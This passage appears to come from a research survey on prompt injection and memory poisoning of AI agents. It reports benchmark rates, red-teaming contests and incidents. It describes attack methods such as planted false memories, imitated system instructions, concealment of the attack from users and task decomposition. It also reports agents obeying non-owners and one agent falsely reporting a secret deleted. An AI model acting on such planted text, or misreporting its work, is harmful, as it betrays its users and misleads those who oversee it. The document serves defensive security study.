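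The attack succeeded at all three stages in 87.5 percent of cases when OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, ran GPT-5.4 and checked the inbox on a schedule. The rate was 75.0 percent when the user asked it to check. With Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's agent software, the rates were 71.4 percent for scheduled checks and 48.2 percent for requested ones. Five kinds of handwritten attack never succeeded on either system.

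The first of these figures is higher because of how the researchers chose their cases. They put each of 200 false memories directly into an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. The last stage was therefore nearly certain to succeed on that agent, and about 91 percent of the memories it stored did affect it later. The test is better evidence of whether an attacker can get a harmful memory stored than of how often an arbitrary false memory does harm.

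Even so, the agent running Sonnet 4.6 stored 73.2 percent of the false memories when it worked on a schedule, whereas in Pulipaka's tests the same model stored about 6 percent of the false memories meant to influence its actions. The studies used different agent software and goals, but a stronger attacker probably explains part of the higher rate. A model's low failure rate against one attack may not hold against another, even when both consist of a single document.

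Some agents load certain memory files at the start of every session, without a retrieval stage. But MemGhost did not depend on this. When the researchers replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, a memory system that searches for relevant entries, the attack still succeeded 85.7 percent of the time in scheduled runs.

### False facts that contain no instruction

A poisoned memory can be a false fact rather than an instruction. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, by Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), includes an attack that plants a false claim that a colleague's email address has changed. If the agent relies on this claim, it will send the next confidential message for that colleague to the attacker, even though it is following the user's instructions. Better separation of instructions from data, as in ASIDE, would not necessarily help, because the agent uses the false address as data.

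Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each running on four models, using emails and calendar invitations to deliver the attacks. The systems stored the planted content about 98 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because most of them store nearly everything they read. Planted memories later changed the agent's behaviour about 60 percent of the time on average. ExpeL, which keeps records of past tasks as examples instead of facts, was the least vulnerable, with rates between 28 and 63 percent depending on the model.

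The researchers then tried an ordinary injection from AgentDojo on the same agents. It succeeded 92 percent of the time on ExpeL, the design that had best resisted false memories, and up to 22 percent of the time on MemoryOS. It almost always failed on the others. The agents stored AgentDojo's text about as often as the purpose-written memories, but it seldom affected a later session because it was not written to match a future request.

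Detection also depended heavily on tone. When asked to look for prompt injections, ChatGPT caught 85 percent of the planted texts that gave orders but only 6 percent of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, caught none of either kind.

### Protecting a memory at each stage

An attack's overall success rate is the product of the rates at which the planted instruction is stored, retrieved and used, so a defender who halves any one of these rates halves the overall risk.

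To stop models from storing false preferences and beliefs, Pulipaka and colleagues added warnings to the system prompt and refined them with an automatic search. On GPT-5.4, this cut storage from 99.4 percent to zero, and an attacker who adapted to the defence raised it to only 2.6 percent. On Kimi K2.6, storage fell from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the adaptive attacker brought it back to 64.6 percent. A simpler warning reduced storage on GPT-5.4 only to 96.8 percent.

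AM-Sentry, a system proposed by Torres and colleagues, checks an agent's memories twice. A language model rates each candidate memory on criteria such as its source and potential for harm before the agent may store it, and a second check screens memories at retrieval. The strictest storage rules let through an average of 15 percent of planted memories on three of the models, but 77 percent on the small Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the rules poorly. With the retrieval check added, the average success rate of attacks from start to finish was below 12 percent on the three stronger models and 20 percent on Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The researchers did not test the system against an attacker who knew about it.

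A user can also ask the agent to report what it checked and did. In Zhang's email test, this reduced the attack's complete success rate on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 from 75.0 to 1.8 percent, mostly because the agent disclosed the change to its memory. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9 percent of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2 percent. The protection depends on someone reading the report and deleting the memory, which is less likely when the agent works on a schedule.

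### Injection rates in system cards

Developers' figures cover newer models than most of these studies, but they mainly measure whether a planted text takes effect during the task in which the agent reads it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports results on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder.

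| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.8. If every attempt were independent and every goal equally hard, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 7.2 percent against Opus 4.8. The measured rates for 15 attempts are lower, which suggests that some goals are much easier to achieve than others, as with repeated jailbreaks.

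Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had done much worse on a Gray Swan test of very strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two sets of figures can't measure the improvement precisely because the number of attempts differs and the attacks may too.

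Safeguards outside the model can lower the attack success rate more than a new model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but with 129 scenarios, the true rate on similar ones could be as high as about 2 percent.

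Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive injections in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that rate is the share of attempts that succeed, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once in up to 56 percent of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeds, the attacker would succeed in fewer than one scenario in 200.

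OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes the results from August 2026. Direct attacks by a user on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. Attacks hidden in tool results succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts on Sol, and in 3.32 and 2.94 percent on the model's other two versions, Terra and Luna. The tests for direct and hidden attacks may not be equally hard, but the gap fits the view that a model that resists attacks from users won't necessarily resist attacks hidden in documents. Sol's 3.77 percent is compatible with its 20.0 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark, because OpenAI counted single attempts and Gray Swan allowed 15.

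Not every developer publishes comparable figures. A June 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and gave most of them for several attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection benchmark results for Gemini 3.

The July and August rates describe models that their developers have since replaced. The greater robustness that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is to jailbreaks, not planted text, and GPT-6.2 Astra's regression on jailbreaks is a reason not to assume that every successor resists injection better. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

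## Public attack competitions

Gray Swan develops its benchmarks partly from attacks that people invent in its Arena, a website where participants compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Gray Swan (2026) reports that this community has more than 23,000 people. A fixed benchmark sends every model the same attacks, so a developer can train against them and raise the score without making the model much harder to break with new attacks. In a competition, participants see how the target responds and change their attacks, and the prizes give them a reason to keep trying for weeks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise argues that evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

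A contest's rules influence its results. A prize for the most successes rewards people who find one reliable attack and reuse it, while a prize for the first success on a target rewards new ideas.

### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each of the 44 scenarios had a simulated agent with tools and rules, and participants had to make it break those rules to reach a set goal. In one, the participant posed as a patient and tried to get a medical clerk agent to reveal someone else's records. In another, the participant wrote part of a search result and tried to make a calendar agent delete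 all its user's events. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to succeed.

Programs checked the tool calls, and three language models voted on anything that needed interpretation. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person. Nobody had a reason to appeal a wrongly accepted success, so the process probably counted too many. Zou and colleagues found some of these errors by hand. In one case, an agent was forbidden to speak French, and a participant got credit for making it repeat a single word that looks almost the same in English.

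The judges accepted more than 62,000 violations, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of target behaviour. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| Goal | Direct chat | Indirect injection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 | 17.1 |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0 | – | 7.0 |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
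| All goals | 5.7 | 27.1 | 12.7 |

Indirect injections succeeded almost five times as often as direct chat attacks, and almost nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. But the two columns cover different scenarios, and in the indirect ones the organisers had already placed the attacker's text where the agent would read it. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous planted text is than a user's message, though hidden attacks also succeeded more often than direct ones in OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6.

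The paper defines its rate as successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts. The table's average of 12.7 percent is therefore well above the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 3.4 percent (62,000 of 1.8 million). But The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports rates of 1.5 to 6.7 percent for individual models. An average over models can't exceed the highest individual rate, so the table and the figures for individual models must use different units.

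### From 3 percent of attempts to nearly every scenario

Zou and colleagues also built a benchmark from the contest, and report that attacks in it succeed nearly 100 percent of the time. This is compatible with the contest's 3.4 percent success rate because there were so many attempts. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 model-scenario pairs, and each pair received an average of about 1,860 attempts, of which 64 succeeded.

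The researchers then filtered these successes with a stricter judge and kept the best, up to five for each pair. This left 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840. They ran these attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. If a selected attack works 40 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attacks will work more than 99 percent of the time.

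Suppose 1,000 people each try a different message on the refund agent and 34 of them get a forbidden refund, a success rate of 3.4 percent. That rate averages over all the attempts, including beginners' mistakes and messages sent only to see how the agent reacts. A tester who collects the 34 messages that worked and sends the agent ten of them will almost certainly get a refund too, so an attacker who already has such a collection is much more likely to succeed than the 3.4 percent rate suggests.

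### Injections that leave no sign for the user

A second Gray Swan contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 41 scenarios included agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

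To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the action the attacker wanted and leave no sign of the attack in its final answer to the user. The researchers call the second condition concealment. Suppose the refund agent sends a buyer's money to the seller's account. The buyer can complain if the agent reports that it followed a note about a changed account, but may not notice for weeks if it says only that the refund is on its way. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the answer for concealment, and sometimes for whether the agent gave a false explanation.

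Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent. The success rate was 4.8 percent for tool use, 3.1 percent for computer use and 2.5 percent for coding. By model, it ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For four models, the table lists the action and the final answer separately. For the Claude models, the first column is calculated from the other two.

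| Model | Took the harmful action | Answer also passed, if it acted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Opus took the harmful action about four times as often as its overall rate suggests, but most of those attempts failed because of what it told the user. The true rates of harmful action may be higher, because participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. They had little reason to submit one if the agent had described the attack to the user. For a developer concerned about payments or deleted files, the action rate is more relevant than the overall rate, because telling the user about a harmful action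 doesn't undo it.

Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In the spring contest, they had broken every model on every target behaviour. The newer models may well be more robust, but the second contest was also harder to win. It required concealment, and Opus received only about 320 attempts per scenario.

### Transfer between models and scenarios

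Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that break one model also break others by rerunning 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two additional ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus and worked 1 percent of the time on Sonnet, but succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on the more vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in the spring, and had also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* put the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50 percent.

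Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but the asymmetry in transfer alone doesn't establish this. If attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, an attack strong enough for Opus would still tend to work on weaker models, whatever the cause of each failure. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which the researchers acknowledge may inflate transfer.

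Either way, someone who doesn't know which model runs the refund agent would do best to develop an attack on the most resistant model available. The asymmetry also makes attacks collected on a weak model a poor test of a strong one. This affects the overall transfer rates, which range from 2.5 percent on Opus to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, because most of the 2,679 attacks were collected on the more vulnerable models. The rates also count attacks retried on the model they had originally broken. At least half of the attacks that had broken Opus worked on it again, so these make up about a third or more of its roughly 67 failures.

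Many attacks failed when tried again, even on the model they had broken. The researchers ran each attack only once per model, so a success in the contest can be luck. Another Gray Swan challenge required each attack to succeed in all of several test cases, and about 7 percent of submissions did.

Some attacks transfer between scenarios with only small changes. In the spring contest, attackers could reuse one template by replacing only the harmful request, and it worked on 58 percent of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. In the second contest, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so a contest's results depend heavily on whether a few skilled people take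 part.

The most common techniques in the spring contest were text that imitates the developer's instructions, text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, and false notices that a new session has begun. All three fit the explanation that models confuse who wrote what. Imitated reasoning also had the highest success rate in the second contest, at 4.3 percent, but nearly all of the 27 techniques that the researchers identified had rates between 3.0 and 4.3 percent. Emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6 percent. Participants usually combined about four techniques in one attempt, so it is hard to tell how much any single technique contributed.

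### Bigger models are not reliably safer

Analyses of both contests compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist better. When Zou and colleagues tested models against the spring contest's winning attacks, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but quite different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi.

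The correlation in the second contest was −0.31. With only 13 models, it would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this result could easily be chance, but the data can't rule out a moderate link. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models resisted better. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability, as Dziemian and colleagues conclude, and a buyer can't infer resistance to injection from general test scores.

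Evidence that reasoning before answering protects models is also mixed. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly in the spring, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the winning attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time with reasoning and 35 percent without. Most models in the second contest ran with reasoning turned off, so their attack success rates may not apply to the way people now use them.

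### Old attacks on new models

The human attacks from the second contest became outdated within a year. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, reran them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and none succeeded, although the judge wrongly marked one as a success. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The two tests use different scenarios, but the contrast shows why resisting all of last year's attacks is little evidence that a model will resist new ones.

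The same researchers gave the contest's scenarios to GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84 percent of scenarios and humans on 13 percent. The human figure is probably the average success rate of individual attacks, and Wallace and colleagues do describe it as an average. The share of scenarios that people broke during the contest must be higher. Dziemian's collection includes 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people broke at least 13 of the 37 scenarios, or more than a third. GPT-Red, unlike the human attackers, could test and revise each attack before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

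Gray Swan opened a larger injection contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on October 20, 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A lower success rate in a future contest could therefore mean stronger models, weaker competitors or both.

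Fredrikson also said that the public Arena uses models with guardrails. The 2025 injection contest asked companies to switch off separate filters, so if the Arena's guardrails include such filters, success rates from the two contests will not be comparable.

Rankings change quickly as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the 2025 injection contest. In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on the injection test in Gray Swan's new public tracker. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which had the worst result, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

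### Real-world frequency and conversation length

A contest can't show how common attacks are. The 3 percent success rates come from attempts by people the organisers invited to attack, so they don't measure how many emails contain injections or how many customers try to cheat a refund agent. Ordinary users also behave differently from contestants and run into problems that contests offer no prizes for finding.

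Contestants also had information that a real attacker would often lack. In the injection contest, they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew the exact tool call they needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their attack success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But GPT-Red later did better than the human contestants on the same scenarios, so the bound applies at most to attackers like those who took part.

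Neither analysis measures the effect of conversation length. In the injection contest, the organisers wrote the conversation beforehand, the participant planted one text, and the agent took one turn, so no one could escalate gradually. The spring contest allowed conversations of several turns, but Zou and colleagues give no success rates by number of turns, and their search for widely reusable attacks covered only single-turn ones. When they reran a multi-turn attack on another model, they kept the original model's earlier replies. As in the STAC experiments, this tests whether a finished transcript works on a new model, but not whether the attacker could have led that model through the same conversation.

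One participant told Gray Swan that jailbreaks are much easier with a longer conversation history or a huge prompt. The participant's example, a fake system prompt of more than 4,000 words, illustrates the huge prompt but not the longer conversation.

Counting successes by number of turns in the contest records would not show whether longer conversations help attackers, because participants decided when to continue. Easy targets fail on the first message, so the long conversations are with hard targets and could have a lower success rate even if every extra turn helped. Prizes for speed also discourage slow approaches. To measure the effect of length, an organiser could randomly assign participants to use either single messages or conversations, with the same budget and prizes for both groups.

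## Live deployments and reported incidents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left the agents' tools and the definition of success much more open than contest organisers do. They set up six agents, each with an email account, a persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell for running commands on its own virtual machine. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software also used in the memory-poisoning experiments. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

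Every agent was supposed to follow the instructions of its owner, who had configured it. Most of the attackers were non-owners, who could message the agent but had no authority over it. The refund agent's customers are in the same position.

### Sustained pressure, instant compliance and refusal

An agent called Ash made a series of concessions under prolonged pressure from a researcher. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained in a public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. Alex rejected this offer and the larger ones that followed. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, offered a record of the deletions as proof, and finally agreed to leave the server. It kept promising to go for more than an hour, but when its owner told it that the server was its own, it immediately agreed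 to stay.

The pressure worked on Ash only up to a point. Ash offered to delete its main memory file, then withdrew the offer and kept refusing, even when another agent argued that a memory wipe would not end its identity. It also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but then answered the next person who wrote because it had no way to mute a conversation.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and for sensitivity to distress made Ash exploitable, and that the attack worked because Ash really had done something wrong, but they did not test either idea. The sequence looks like gradual escalation, with each demand building on the last concession. However, the researchers don't report anyone asking Ash to leave in a first message, so it is unclear how much of the hour the attacker needed.

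Agents complied with other requests without being pressured. A non-owner asked two agents, Mira and Doug, to list files, transfer data and run commands on their owner's machine. The agents carried out most of these requests, although the non-owner gave no clear reason and the owner gained nothing. Another non-owner claimed to be short of time and got Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

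In one case, a long history with an attacker protected the agent Ash until he started a new conversation. The attacker, who was not Ash's owner, had asked for sensitive information so often that Ash had begun treating him with suspicion. He changed his Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in the same channel, but Ash identified him by his account number, which had not changed. He then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion there, so it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. A test limited to one conversation would have missed this failure.

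The agents also resisted some determined attempts. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread a malicious message to other agents, first by encoding it, then by putting the instructions in an image, and then by imitating system commands. The agent decoded the hidden text, identified its purpose and refused. It kept refusing through more than 14 variations of the imitated commands. Another researcher emailed an agent asking it to forge a sender's address, presented the request as a technical challenge and then as a harmless exercise, and failed each time.

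The clearest long-horizon attack in the study used a shared document. A non-owner persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to it in memory. He later edited the document to add special days on which agents should behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to check the rules, it tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because he had put their names on a list of banned members. In most memory-poisoning experiments, the attacker has to plant the harmful content in memory, but Ash stored only a link, so the attacker could keep changing the instructions without altering its memory again.

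### What a case study can establish

A single documented success shows that an attack can work against a particular agent in a particular configuration, but not how often it would work. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Readers can't calculate a rate from the paper's eleven cases of failure and five of resistance, because the researchers ran many more attempts than they describe and did not document every unsuccessful one. Several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one of them found the private-channel method.

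The same caution applies to the refusals, since an agent that resisted one person's 14 variations might accept another. The agents were also early prototypes with broad permissions and faulty scheduling software, so a commercial product might fail less often or in different ways.

Case studies are still useful because they can reveal failures that no one thought to include in a benchmark. In an earlier exchange, Ash had promised to erase a secret that a non-owner had sent by email. It had no tool to delete a single message, so it disabled its own email program and reported success, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash would have received some credit on a benchmark that measured only whether it kept the secret, and more on one that checked its final report.

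### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by targeting an AI support assistant that Meta had introduced to help people regain access to their accounts. They needed far less conversation than Alex did. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31.

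Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, which pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker disguised where the connection came from, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to set a new password. The hackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior official of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

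On this description, the decisive step was a single plain request. The attacker did not use repeated pressure, disguise the wording or hide the goal in smaller steps. An experiment comparing single-message jailbreaks with conversational ones would have revealed little about this attack, because the attacker did not need a jailbreak.

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes a notice letter in which Meta states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check whether the new address matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent a reset link to the stranger instead of rejecting the request.

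Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs quotes, compares the attack to social engineering, in which a caller talks a human support worker into granting access. He considers chatbots just as eager to help and just as easy to trick. The comparison fits in one respect, since the attackers pretended to own the accounts. But neither a model nor a human clerk could tell from the chat alone whether the person typing owns the account.

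The incident was mainly a missing identity check, exploited through a chatbot. If the reset software had compared the addresses, the model could have agreed to every request without giving attackers access. If Meta had only trained the model to refuse more suspicious requests, some attackers would have failed, but others would have found better stories, and real owners would have had more trouble getting help. According to the hackers, the attack also failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The conversation with the chatbot could be the same for those accounts, but a check outside the model blocked the attack.

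The cause remains uncertain because Meta has an interest in describing the problem as an ordinary bug, and outsiders can't inspect the assistant's instructions or conversations. A security blog quoted by Krebs described relinking a lost email address as one of the assistant's tasks. If so, Meta would have needed some proof of ownership beyond comparing addresses, because a person who has lost an old address must supply a new one. In response, Meta both disabled the chatbot and removed the code that allowed it to reset accounts.

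The refund agent would have the same weakness if its refund tool sent money to any account number the agent gave it. The marketplace could then spend months making the agent harder to persuade and still lose money to a customer who simply asked for a payment.

The figure of 20,225 is an estimate. SecurityWeek reports that Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts the attackers had probably entered. Meta's lawyer told the Maine authorities that the true number could be smaller, since the rightful owners may have entered some of those accounts themselves. None of these reports gives the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from them.

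### An espionage campaign split into ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that depended on misleading the model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

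The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each operation into technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results. The record of the whole attack stayed in that software, so Claude did not see the malicious purpose that connected the jobs.

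This attack used decomposition, and the agent carried out the pieces itself. Anthropic estimates that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as using stolen passwords or extracting data.

Anthropic says the false role was the key to getting Claude to take part. That is plausible, but a company investigating an attack can't rerun it without the role to see what changes. Dividing the work into tasks might have been enough to get Claude to do many of them, since security staff routinely run network tests. The evidence does show that skilled attackers combine techniques that researchers usually test separately.

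The campaign's length both helped the group and exposed it. Claude kept the context of an operation across sessions over several days, so the group could resume a complex campaign without reconstructing its progress by hand. But Anthropic also reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Although any one task might have looked like a security test, thousands of requests, sent faster than a person could type, were much harder to explain.

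The campaign's 80 to 90 percent figure describes how the operators split the work between people and machines. The handful of intrusions among 30 targets reflects the targets' defences as well as Claude's compliance, so neither number is an attack success rate. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so some attempts probably failed because Claude did the work badly rather than because it refused. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused a task or how many similar groups gave up early.

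### Why incident counts do not give a rate

The number of incidents that become public depends on three quantities:

R = N × p × d

A benchmark uses a fixed number of attempts and is designed to record every success, so it can measure the chance that an attempt succeeds. An incident report adds to the count of reported successes, but it usually doesn't include the number of attempts or the chance that a success is noticed and reported.

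Suppose the marketplace's customers try to obtain forbidden refunds 100,000 times with single messages and 1,000 times through long conversations. The marketplace discovers 30 successes from single messages and 3 from long conversations. Single messages account for ten times as many known incidents, but their success rate is 0.03 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for long conversations. If the fraud team also misses nine out of ten successful gradual attacks because each message looks innocent, the real rate for conversations is 3 percent.

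Some kinds of attack are much more likely to be detected than others. People notice when they can't log in to Instagram, and hackers who deface a famous account want everyone to notice. But a user whose agent saved a false address without telling them may never connect it with a confidential email that went to the wrong person months later. Publicly reported incidents therefore probably overrepresent quick, visible attacks.

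The public record also omits incidents that companies choose not to disclose. Meta's figure is public because companies notify states such as Maine of breaches of personal data, but a shop that loses money to a persuasive customer may prefer to say nothing. Anthropic investigates misuse of Claude and acknowledges that it can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. If one developer searches its logs more thoroughly than another, it will report more incidents even if its models are no easier to misuse.

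The number of groups in these reports doesn't show how fast misuse is growing. A catalogue entry for a later Anthropic misuse report, from September 2026, lists 37 labelled groups, whereas the espionage report concerned one, but the later report covers a wider range of activity. Even two reports with the same scope could list different numbers of groups because the company had improved its detection.

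One takeover can justify fixing a reset system even when the total number of conversations is unknown, just as one plane crash can justify replacing a part. But the marketplace couldn't use these incidents to decide whether to spend its money on long conversations or on single requests, because it would also need data on conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### Safeguards in long conversations without an attacker

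OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This can happen without an attacker. In the post's example, ChatGPT might at first correctly mention a suicide hotline to a user in crisis, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

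The change in the model's behaviour resembles what an attacker tries to produce, although a person in distress isn't attempting a jailbreak. The explanations based on accumulated text and on gaps in training would both predict this change. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but did not say how often it occurred or how long conversations had become when it began.

Two months later, OpenAI published some measurements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations that it had based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version.

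The two figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show that long conversations had become safer than others. OpenAI doesn't specify whether 95 percent is the share of acceptable replies or the share of whole conversations without a failure, which would be a much better result. The grading is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

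The October post also gives rates for ordinary traffic, which are rare in this field. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how often sensitive situations arise, not how often the model handles them badly. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent after its changes, but the remaining rate could be high or low, depending on the starting rate. It warned that the error rates from its difficult tests do not represent normal use.

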